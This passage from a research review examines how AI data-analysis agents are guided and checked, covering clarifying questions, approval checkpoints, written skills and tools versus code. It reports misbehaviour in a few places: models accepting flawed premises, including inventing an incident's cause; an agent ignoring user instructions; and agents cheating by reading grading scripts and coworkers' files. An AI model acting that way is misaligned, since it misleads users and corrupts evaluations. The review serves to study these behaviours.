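The tool asked only 40 questions in 38 sessions, and mental demand did not differ significantly between versions. Questions helped most on the three tasks with complex or conditional operations, where they saved two to three minutes. Students took slightly longer with questions on two easier tasks, but each of those averages is based on only about five or six people.

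The students had a written description of the task, so they always knew what result they needed. If they submitted a wrong script, they had to try again. The test therefore shows that questions can save time for people who know the answers, but it can't show whether questions make people more likely to accept a wrong result.

### Checking the agent's assumptions afterwards

An agent can also go ahead without asking and show its assumptions for the user to correct. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this idea. It compared an ordinary chat tool with two tools that let users edit the AI's assumptions and code. One went through the analysis a step at a time, and the other presented all the assumptions, then a full plan, then the code.

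The 18 participants all analysed data regularly and knew Python. They did two tasks with each tool. Kazemitabaar and colleagues chose tasks that the AI, GPT-4 Turbo, got wrong in every trial run unless a person stepped in. One task asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, but the data listed Nivea under several sub-brands.

Participants felt more in control with the editable tools than with the chat and found mistakes easier to fix, but their success and completion times did not differ significantly. They knew that finding the AI's mistakes was their job, yet in 31 of 108 attempts they said they had finished when an error remained. They needed 13 hints about remaining errors with the chat, 10 with the full plan and 8 with the step-by-step tool, but these differences could be due to chance. They felt more overwhelmed by information with the full plan than with the chat.

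GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and a current model might avoid many of these errors. People's difficulty in finding them is less likely to have changed. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, later found the same difficulty among people who can't program. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI analyses of a TV company's sales. Participants read plain-language explanations instead of code. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, participants missed many serious flaws, including some that nobody found.

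Several of these flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Most didn't point out that the AI had ignored seasonal effects when explaining peaks in sales, although seasonality is basic knowledge in marketing. People were better at spotting something wrong in the explanation than something missing from it, so they could easily overlook a missing filter.

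Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 other professionals. When the explanation was split into clear steps, eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives distracted people from a simple mistake. But on four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, and the samples were very small, so the results don't clearly favour either format.

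Newer tools let people step in while a long analysis is running. *AdaLens* (2026) shows the agent's work as an evolving storyline that users can inspect and redirect. Twelve students tried it on a 15-minute task and rated its usability, but these ratings can't show whether stepping in led to more correct results.

### Approving decisions at set points

A third option is for the agent to stop at fixed points and wait for the user. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, built a system that estimates how likely part of a structure, such as a steel column, is to fail. Language models set up the problem and write the code, and tested solvers calculate the result. The system can pause at four points:

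1. **Missing information:** the user supplies anything that the problem description left out or made unclear.
2. **Type of method:** the user confirms the recommended type of calculation or switches to another.
3. **Specific method:** if the user has confirmed an advanced type, they choose one method within it.
4. **Refinement:** after a quick first estimate, the user can accept or decline a more precise one.

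The user can ask for an explanation at any of these points, after which the system returns to the same decision.

The four points require very different knowledge. An engineer checking a column probably knows its length and load. Choosing between two advanced sampling methods takes expertise that the system is meant to make unnecessary. A non-expert can approve the recommended method but has little basis for rejecting it. Jeon and colleagues evaluated the system on 20 benchmark problems, not with users, so it is unclear whether people would catch a bad recommendation.

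A business-data agent could make the same mistake. A sales manager can say whether they want refunds deducted, but may not know whether to approve the way the agent joins two tables.

### What each approach asks of the user

| Form of involvement | Knowledge the user needs | Attention it takes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions beforehand | What they want, and any business rule the question concerns | A few short choices | They check the result less carefully |
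| Approving decisions at set points | Whether the proposed step is right | Repeated interruptions, possibly during a long run | They approve out of habit |
| Checking assumptions afterwards | What a correct analysis would include | A careful read of the whole analysis | They miss errors, especially omissions |

Answering questions usually takes people the least effort, if the questions are about their own goals. Research cited in *PleaSQLarify* (2026) found that non-experts strongly prefer choosing from options to writing a detailed request at the start. All the questions in Dango and *Is That Clear?* were multiple-choice, so their results may not apply to open questions that take longer to answer.

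Checking the analysis is the most demanding step, and people do it in different ways. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes earlier research in which 22 analysts checked AI-generated analyses. Those comfortable with code read it, while others relied on plain-language explanations or went back to the original data. A business user who can't do any of these well has to accept the result without verifying it.

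A system can also combine these forms of involvement. Dango's users answered questions first and could then correct the script's steps. Since people look less closely at the parts they have been asked about, Zheng and colleagues suggest the system should run extra checks on those parts.

### How human answers fail

**The user may not know the answer.** In the management experiment, one of the AI's questions was about the outcome of an upcoming AI safety summit. The expert could answer because the scenario was fictional, and the answer then appeared in the clarified task as confirmed intelligence. A real manager could only have guessed. If an agent treats a guess as a fact, the uncertainty remains but is hidden. When the user doesn't know, the agent can still give the result under each reading, as in the table of sales growth figures.

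**The user answers wrongly.** *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) notes that real users may give incorrect or ambiguous replies, but leaves testing this to future work. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested something similar by putting flawed premises into three of their clarified tasks. One task required a company to move half of its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100% of their current level. Four models each attempted the three tasks, and they accepted the flawed premise in five of the 12 cases. In a sixth case, GPT-5.1 pointed out the problem but tried to comply anyway. Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged all three premises, while DeepSeek 3.2 accepted all three, including an instruction to invent the cause of an incident. The comparison is rough because there was only one task for each kind of flaw. A channel for users' replies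 can also carry hostile instructions, so an agent shouldn't trust everything that arrives through it.

**The user approves without checking.** Most of the evidence comes from agents that ask permission to run commands or open files. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. A data agent that asks a manager to approve a long SQL query creates much the same problem.

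A record of approvals can therefore be misleading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. People's own accounts of how much they check are not very reliable either. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said they check what AI tells them. In *Is That Clear?*, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when working with AI, yet the group as a whole accepted almost half of the faulty recommendations.

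People don't always act on the problems they notice. After the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the fault, and in 90% of those where they had only suspected something was wrong.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring whether human approval works as a safeguard. A company can record how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. It can also insert proposals with important errors, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

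## Do step-by-step instructions make the analysis more reliable?

A company can write down in advance what the agent should know and do, instead of relying on the user to answer questions or check results. This helps when the instructions contain specialised knowledge that the agent lacks. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that procedures written by people raised agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Agents that wrote their own procedures did worse than agents with none. There is much less evidence that prescribing the order of the steps helps.

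### Four kinds of instruction

Suppose a manager at a software company asks an agent for September's customer churn, the share of customers who left. The company had 1,000 accounts on 1 September, 200 of them free trials. During the month, 120 of those accounts closed, including 70 trials. Without further guidance, the agent may divide 120 by 1,000 and report 12%.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Effect |
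|---|---|---|
| Fuller statement of the goal | "Give the share of paying customers on 1 September who had left by 30 September." | Trials no longer count, so churn is 50 / 800, or 6.25% |
| Domain facts | "When a customer changes plan, the billing system closes the old account and opens a new one." | Ten of the 50 closures were plan changes, so churn is 40 / 800, or 5% |
| Prescribed sequence of steps | "List the paying accounts on 1 September, mark the closures, remove plan changes, divide, then check that customers kept and lost add up to 800." | The agent is less likely to skip a step, and the check may expose a bad join |
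| Fixed pipeline of specialised agents | One agent settles the definition, another finds the tables, a third calculates and a fourth writes the report | Each agent has a narrower job and less to read |

In practice, step-by-step instructions can also contain facts about the data. An agent told to "remove plan changes" learns that some closures are only plan changes. If it does better with the list of steps, it may have needed only that fact.

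### Facts from experts

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) was an early test of giving agents domain knowledge. It used 102 data tasks from published papers in fields such as bioinformatics and geography. For each task, experts supplied up to three pieces of knowledge, such as a formula, an explanation of a term or an example of how to use a software package. Each agent attempted every task three times with this knowledge and three times without it, and its best attempt under each condition counted.

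The experts' knowledge made little difference to the best agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could run and correct its own code, solved 32.4% of the tasks without it and 34.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview went from 42.2% to 41.2%. GPT-4o gained the most, from 19.6% to 27.5%, in a setup that included a web browser. It was the only model that used the browser to look up more about what the experts mentioned.

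Most agents also wrote more programs that crashed when they were given the experts' knowledge. The share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs that ran without errors fell from 92.2% to 86.3%. The experts often recommended specialised packages, and the models misused them or called functions that didn't exist. Without that advice, the models stuck to packages they knew, but some of their programs ran without producing anything useful, for instance because they drew an empty figure. Some of the extra crashes may therefore have replaced silent errors, which are harder to notice.

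These models are old, but written hints also did little for the newer ones that Ma and colleagues tested.

### Procedures written by people

SkillsBench tests a fuller kind of guidance called a skill, which is a folder containing written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates and reference notes. The agent sees a one-line description of each skill and decides whether to open it. The benchmark has 87 tasks, from finance and office work to natural science, and an automatic test grades each result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with skills and three times without.

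All 18 combinations did better with skills, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Some of the largest gains were in data analysis:

| Task | What the skill supplied | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find measuring stations at risk of flooding from river-flow records | The standard US method for estimating flood frequency, with the exact function calls | 1.9% | 68.5% |
| Analyse hedge funds' holdings from regulatory filings | Where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters | 0% | 68.5% |
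| Build Excel pivot tables from population and income data | How to create a pivot table in code | 1.9% | 40.7% |

In the flood task, agents without the skill used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. Knowing which distribution to use might have helped them more than the sequence of steps.

The average gain of 16.6 points is probably larger than a typical company would see. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

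Agents in SkillsBench also had only the skills meant for their task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load, and further when they had to pick the right ones out of a larger collection. A company with hundreds of procedures could have the same problem.

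### When instructions do harm

Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, which is four of a task's 54 runs and may be chance. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, with fewer agents, skills lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks, one of them by 39.3 points. The worst cases were tasks that agents already did well and for which the skill gave conflicting guidance.

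Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills to see what went wrong. Some skills led agents to use a heavier method than the task needed. Others required a framework that the agents couldn't debug. In one economics task, agents had to remove trends from data and compute a correlation, and they followed a generic recipe instead of a more direct approach that worked better. These skills described a single correct procedure without explaining when it applied or what to do if it failed.

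A step that is usually sound can still ruin a particular analysis. Suppose the churn instructions include the common cleaning step "delete rows with missing values". Customers who stayed have no closing date, so this step deletes all of them. Only customers who closed their accounts remain, and the calculated churn rate is 100%. An agent might notice a result that absurd, but a step that wrongly deleted a tenth of the customers would be harder to spot.

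Even a correct procedure can make results worse if the agent can't carry it out. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents the reference solutions to AI research tasks. Scores rose on tasks that called for a new design, because the agents no longer had to find one. But scores fell on tasks about building, filtering and augmenting datasets, where the agents made coding errors while trying to copy the solution exactly.

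Long instructions may also crowd out other information. Skills with short instructions raised success by 19.0 points, medium-length ones by 21.5, detailed ones by 14.5, and the longest by only 0.7. Length may not be the cause, because each group contained different tasks and only five tasks had the longest instructions. The setup could also have made length matter more, because agents kept only the latest 8,000 tokens of their work in view. A long document took up much of that space and could drop out of it before the agent finished.

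### Procedures written by a model

Writing good procedures takes experts' time, but having models write them led to worse results in SkillsBench than using none at all. Each of three agents wrote procedures, called skills, for every task, and a fresh copy of that agent then used them. With these skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 34.9% instead of 43.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 35.5% instead of 46.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.5% instead of 36.0%.

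Bad advice explains only part of this. In 10 of the 12 GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skills. In some Claude runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. But agents that did use a flawed skill could follow it without question. In a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, the model-written skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both runs used the script without checking the units and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the skill may have imposed one reading of an ambiguous file.

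Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, put the instructions directly into the prompt, so the models didn't have to open a file to read them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one general set of instructions, or skill, for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, writing SQL, running statistical tests and producing reports. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks.

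| Added to the task prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3% |
| Full data-science skill | 67.5% |
| Equally long instructions about setting up office supplies | 66.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The full skill did no better than irrelevant text of the same length, and it made the input about 4.5 times as long. Huang also tested the procedure alone, with worked examples, and with reference notes, and none of these versions helped. With the procedure and examples, 20 task-model pairs went from fail to pass and 19 went from pass to fail, so the changes nearly canceled out in the average. Some of the failures arose when the skill and the task called for different conventions, such as how to fill in missing values.

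Huang didn't include a skill written by an expert, so the test can't show whether better instructions would have helped on these tasks. The models were also fairly old and had to answer in one attempt, without exploring the data. Still, the result fits SkillsBench. A general procedure for cleaning data mostly repeats information a model already has.

### Instructions one stage at a time

A user can also guide the agent during the analysis. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built 25 tasks from recent data-analysis notebooks on Kaggle. A language model with a list of the original analyst's decisions, such as treating missing spending figures as zero, played the user and gave the agent instructions one stage at a time. The agent succeeded if its final predictions were at least as good as the analyst's.

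The three best agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each succeeded on 40% of the tasks. Claude often went ahead without waiting for instructions. In one task, it finished its analysis early and disregarded the user's advice on how to process the text data. Gemini instead repeatedly stopped for approval, sometimes until it ran out of turns. DeepSeek-V3 was also inconsistent, succeeding on about 25% of tasks in a single attempt but on only 5% in all three attempts.

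In another experiment, the user gave DeepSeek-V3 precise steps sufficient to reproduce the analyst's method. It matched the analyst on 38% of 21 tasks, compared with 24% of the original 25 with vaguer guidance. But it submitted a valid file on only 81% of tasks, down from 96%, and took nearly twice as long. With so few tasks, the gain in success could easily be due to chance. The precise steps also contained more information, so any real gain might come from that information rather than from having steps to follow.

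### Splitting the work among specialised agents

The most rigid way to prescribe steps is to build them into the software as a fixed pipeline. Rahman and colleagues note that fixed pipelines are useful when an analysis must be reproducible, while flexible plans suit exploratory work, which often requires returning to an earlier stage.

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) tested a pipeline for answering questions about public data. One agent clarifies the user's intent, another finds a dataset, a third analyses it and a fourth writes a report. If a user asks how many adults have high blood pressure, the first agent proposes defining adults as "aged 18 and older" and high blood pressure as "at least 140/90 mmHg", then asks the user to confirm.

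Part of the reason for using specialised agents is that each one has a shorter context. A model's attention weights add up to 1, so a longer context leaves less attention, on average, for each piece of text.

Montazeri and colleagues measured what each stage contributed by removing one stage at a time and leaving a coordinating agent to do that stage's work. Another language model compared the reports from the full and reduced systems on 50 questions. The table shows how often the full system won, with ties counted as half a win.

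| Model | Consistency, no clarifying agent | Completeness, no clarifying agent | Consistency, no analysis agent | Completeness, no analysis agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 90.0% | 100.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.3% | 89.8% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 63.3% | 73.5% | 42.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 73.5% | 71.4% | 79.6% |

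The full system usually won, but these figures don't measure accuracy. The judge assessed completeness by which report better covered intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps and conclusions, which gives an obvious advantage to a system with a separate agent for each. "Consistency" meant that a report didn't contradict itself and that its claims matched its evidence, so a report could be consistent even if it answered the wrong question.

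With GPT-4o Mini, the judge rated the reports written without the analysis agent as more consistent more often than not. Montazeri and colleagues interpret the 42.0% result for this model as a sign that it relied on the agent to get facts right, but the result suggests the reverse. Their account of outright failures is more persuasive. Removing the analysis or dataset-finding agent often left the system with no meaningful output, while removing the clarifying or report-writing agent mostly made the report worse.

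### Is it the information or the order?

Extra information can help agents even when it doesn't prescribe an order of steps. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents made over 20% fewer queries when given hints such as which column held the relevant data, though the number of queries reflects effort, not accuracy. More information doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *InData* (2025), even a full Python solution and sample rows raised one tool-using model's success on hard questions only from 69.6% to 74.9%.

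The clearest evidence on the order of steps comes from programming. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software problems under eight variations of a plan. The standard plan helped, as did periodic reminders of it, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. The same standard plan covered many different problems, so it could contain little information about any one of them, and the order of its steps probably helped in itself. Data analysis may differ, because an analyst's findings often change the next step.

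*ScienceCUA* (2026) separately tested procedures and reference notes, such as command syntax and the allowed values of settings, on tasks in scientific software. Each kind of guidance helped, and agents did best with both. But a procedure for a particular program also contains facts about that program, so these results don't isolate the effect of putting the instructions in order. A cleaner test, which no one seems to have published, would give data-analysis agents the same facts twice, once as an unordered list and once as steps.

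### Do better models need less guidance?

The SkillsBench results don't show that guidance becomes less useful as models improve. The table lists six of the models that ran in the same harness, OpenHands. The last column gives the gain from skills as a share of the runs that failed without them.

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 33% |
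| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 19% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model without skills and still gained a lot, while the weakest model gained least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the instructions. Gains also depended on the harness, with Claude Opus 4.7 gaining 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands. None of these models is among the strongest available now, but *ScienceCUA* also found gains with a newer model, Grok 4.6.

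The benefit probably depends on what the instructions contain. In SkillsBench, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, subjects that models already handle well. As models learn more specialised methods, instructions that explain those methods should become less useful, and they may even do harm. OpenAI reported that highly prescriptive prompts worsened its in-house data agent's results. Instructions that give facts about a particular company should remain useful. A better model may already be able to estimate flood risk, but it can't learn from its training that the company's billing system closes an account whenever a customer changes plan.

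## Are fixed tools more reliable than letting the agent write code?

Fixed tools are usually no more reliable than letting the agent write code if each tool does only a small part of the work. In *InData*, the best of 15 open models answered 94.0% of hard questions correctly by writing Python, but only 69.6% by calling predefined tools. Newer models also scored higher on professional analysis with a general command line than with a catalogue of tools. Fixed operations did better in one comparison, in which the model filled in a single form and software that had already been tested turned the form into a complete query.

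### Two views from 2024

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for specially designed tools. Its programming agent has commands made for language models, such as an edit command that replaces chosen lines of a file, shows the result and rejects edits with syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent fixed 18.0% of 300 real software problems. The same model fixed 11.0% with only a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points is larger because it compares the agent with a weaker shell agent that had no worked example.

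*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for letting agents write code. Its method, CodeAct, lets an agent call tools from Python instead of sending a separate request for each call. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 74.4% with Python and 53.7% with the next best format, and took about two fewer turns. On a test of single calls, the same model scored 76.7% with Python and 82.7% with JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Python's advantage therefore seems to come from combining calls, for example by looping over a list or storing a result for later.

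The two findings are compatible. SWE-agent kept the shell and added better commands to it, so its success doesn't show that an agent does better when it can't write code.

### InData: no code allowed

*InData* tests a stricter rule, under which the agent can only call tools, for security reasons. A hospital, for example, may not want a model to see patient records or run unchecked code that could leak or damage them. The tools can read the data but not change it, and they never return rows. A filter saves its output to a temporary file and gives the agent only the file's name.

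Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 100 tools, almost all of which do one simple thing, such as listing a table's columns, computing a mean or filtering rows. It also wrote questions about 114 small tables from Kaggle. After filtering, 2,063 questions remained: 484 easy, 369 medium and 1,210 hard. Gemini was instructed to write hard questions that require at least ten tool calls.

Fifteen open models answered the questions in two ways. In the code condition, the model saw the question and five rows of the table, then wrote one Python function. In the tool condition, it saw descriptions of all 100 tools and made one call per turn, with up to 40 turns for a hard question. Here are the results for six of the models:

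| Model | Easy, Python | Easy, tools | Hard, Python | Hard, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 97.5% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 67.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.5% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.5% | 92.4% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.4% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 7.5% |
| ToolACE-8B (trained to call tools) | 90.9% | 40.9% | 56.3% | 2.9% |

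The large models answered easy questions about equally well with fixed tools and with code they wrote themselves. On hard questions, all 15 models did worse with fixed tools, including those trained specifically to call tools.

### One hard question as a chain of calls

One hard question concerns a table of water use by country and year. The agent must first remove every row whose groundwater depletion rate is more than two standard deviations above the mean. From what is left, it keeps the 2018 rows for countries with rainfall below the 2018 median. It then divides the 90th percentile of agricultural water use by the 10th percentile of industrial water use. This is one way to do it with small tools:

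| Call | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the columns | Column names |
| 2 | Mean depletion rate | Number |
| 3 | Standard deviation of the depletion rate | Number |
| 4 | Multiply the standard deviation by 2 | Number |
| 5 | Add the mean | Cutoff |
| 6 | Keep rows at or below the cutoff | File A |
| 7 | Keep rows of A from 2018 | File B |
| 8 | Median rainfall in B | Number |
| 9 | Keep rows of B below that median | File C |
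| 10 | 90th percentile of agricultural use in C | Number |
| 11 | 10th percentile of industrial use in C | Number |
| 12 | Divide the first percentile by the second | Ratio |
| 13 | Report the ratio | – |

At each tool call, the agent has to copy the right number or file name from an earlier call. If it filters the original table at step 7 instead of file A, every later call still runs, but the calculation includes rows it had already removed. A Python program can do the same analysis in about six lines and keeps the intermediate results in named variables, so the model doesn't have to copy them.

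### How small errors add up

On hard questions, gpt-oss-120b made about 16 calls on average. If errors are independent and the agent repairs none of them, as in the earlier estimate for a 30-step chain, its success rate equals p¹⁶, where p is the chance that a single call is right. Its actual success rate therefore implies:

p = 0.696^(1/16) ≈ 0.978

An agent that gets 97.8% of its calls right would therefore fail three in ten of these questions. To match its 94.0% accuracy with Python, it would need to get 99.6% of calls right.

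The assumptions are only roughly true. The model made an average of 1.4 calls per hard question that named a nonexistent tool or caused an error, and it could retry after reading the error message. The 97.8% is therefore closer to a success rate after retries. Errors also tend to cluster. When SWE-agent tried to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit.

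The number of calls doesn't explain all the failures either. Easy questions were meant to take no more than three calls, and gpt-oss-120b got 97.3% of them right, or about 99.1% per call if each question took three. At that rate, a chain of 16 calls would succeed 86% of the time, well above the actual 69.6%. Something else about the hard questions, or about the tools, must account for the remaining failures.

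One cause may be that the agent recovers badly from small surprises. In another experiment, the researchers slightly changed the column names in the hard questions, for example writing "patient age" for a column called "patient_age". The agent could look up the correct name with one or two extra calls, which at 97.8% per call should have lowered accuracy by about three points. Instead, accuracy fell by almost nine points, from 69.6% to 61.0%. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment with Python, so an agent that writes code might do worse too. But users rarely type column names exactly, so a tool-based agent would probably score below 69.6% in practice.

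### Was the comparison fair to the tools?

The selection of questions favoured code. Five models each wrote a Python solution to every question, and a question stayed in the test only if at least four solutions ran and all of those gave the same answer. This removed almost half of the hard questions. It guaranteed that Python could solve the rest, but nobody checked whether the tools could. It also probably removed many ambiguous questions, so *InData* mostly measures how well a model carries out a clear request, not how well it interprets an ambiguous one.

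With extra help, two of the best models solved 85.1% of the hard questions between them. The rest may need an operation that the tools lack. On the questions with a known tool-based solution, gpt-oss-120b scored 79.4%. Missing tools may therefore explain part of the gap, but this score is still well below 94.0%.

The model also had a better view of the data in the code condition, because it saw five sample rows. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Ros (2026) warns about this kind of comparison because taking away a tool may remove both an operation and a view of the data, and a drop in success can't show which one the agent needed.

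The extra help, which consisted of the sample rows and Python solution mentioned in the last section, partly separates the two. gpt-oss-120b could read the solution but not run it, and its score rose only to 74.9%. The missing rows therefore probably explain no more than about 5 points of the 24-point gap between tools and code. The model still failed a quarter of the questions even when shown a correct method, so its main difficulty was carrying out the method with these tools.

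In other ways, the test favoured the tools. The Python function had to work the first time, while the tool-using agent could read error messages and try again. Gemini was also given the list of tools and told to write only questions that they could answer. Real users don't know what an agent's tools can do, so the share of their questions that the tools can express at all, called coverage, would probably be lower.

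The type of failure matters as well as the number, because a visible failure, such as giving up, is less dangerous than a silent error. With tools, gpt-oss-120b reached the turn limit on 15% of hard questions and gave up on 9%. It reported an answer to 76.0% and was right on 69.6%, so it gave a wrong answer to at least 6.4%. With Python it failed on 6.0%, including programs that crashed. If few of its unfinished runs counted as correct, most of the accuracy it lost by using tools came from visible failures. This was not true of Qwen3-Next-80B, which reported an answer to 85.6% of the questions but was right on only 67.5%, so it gave a wrong answer to at least 18%.

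### Newer models with a shell

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and reconciling survey results. The agents worked with a shell, with 20 predefined tools for spreadsheets, documents and other files, or with both. In a fourth setup, they could write programs that could act only through the 20 tools. The table shows the average share of grading criteria that each agent met.

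| Interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that call only those tools | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Tools and shell | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell only | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Across both models, the agent scored 6.2 points higher with the shell than with the tools (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.7) and used 46% fewer tokens. Writing programs let the agent loop and store results, as in CodeAct, but didn't improve its score (second row). The shell's advantage here therefore probably came more from letting the agent do things that the 20 tools couldn't than from combining calls.

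Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, did find a benefit from combining calls in code. They had 14 models call the same functions either through JSON or from Python. In chains of at least 12 calls, the models were 18.8 points more accurate with Python. But few chains were that long. The dummy functions also only repeated their inputs, so the models had to work out the intermediate results some other way, which is easier in Python.

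A shell also gives an agent more ways to cheat. While developing a second test, set in a simulated software company, Mak and colleagues saw agents take answers from published grading scripts and read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the runs they reported.

Neither interface made up for missing business knowledge. On the professional tasks, whichever interface they used, agents failed mainly because they omitted requirements, misapplied the field's rules or definitions, gave wrong numbers, or used the wrong format.

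### Do extra tools help an agent that can already run code?

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three interfaces for two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The interfaces were the agent's usual tools, a shell without the file-editing tools, and a single execute_code tool that runs Python and shell commands. Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs three times with each interface. The table compares execute_code with whichever of the other two interfaces was cheaper.

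| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

The interface affected the cost more than the results. Claude Code's extra cost on repairs came largely from failed runs and almost disappeared on tasks the agent could solve with every interface.

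These results don't contradict *InData*, because all three interfaces let the agent run code. They suggest that an agent that can run code gains little from extra tools, not that tools can replace code. The computing tasks were also too easy to show much difference. With every interface, Claude Code passed 92 of the 93 tasks in most runs, and Codex passed 89. The repairs are a better test because many of them failed whichever interface the agent used.

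### When a fixed form beats a free query

Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, found a case where limiting the model made it more accurate. The task was to answer questions about program code, such as whether a user's input can reach a database call, with a tool named Joern. Joern has its own query language, CPGQL, which is rare in the text that models learn from. Narasimhan compared three methods:

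- **Direct query:** The model writes the CPGQL query itself.
- **Form:** The model fills in a short JSON form with fields such as the type of query and the start and end points. Tested software turns the form into CPGQL.
- **Tool calls:** The model calls up to five different analysis tools, one after another, for at most ten steps.

Each figure is the share of 60 runs (20 tasks, each run three times) that gave the right result. Most of the tool-call runs with Llama 3.3 70B failed for technical reasons, so Narasimhan left them out.

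| Model | Direct query | Form | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The form and the tools both limited the model, but only the form helped. With the form, the model described the whole request once, and the software did the rest. With tools, it had to choose several operations and combine their results, and some runs ended without an answer. Part of the gap comes from grading, which was harsher on the text answers that tool-using agents wrote. More lenient grading raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score with tools from 25.0% to 35.0%, still the lowest of the three.

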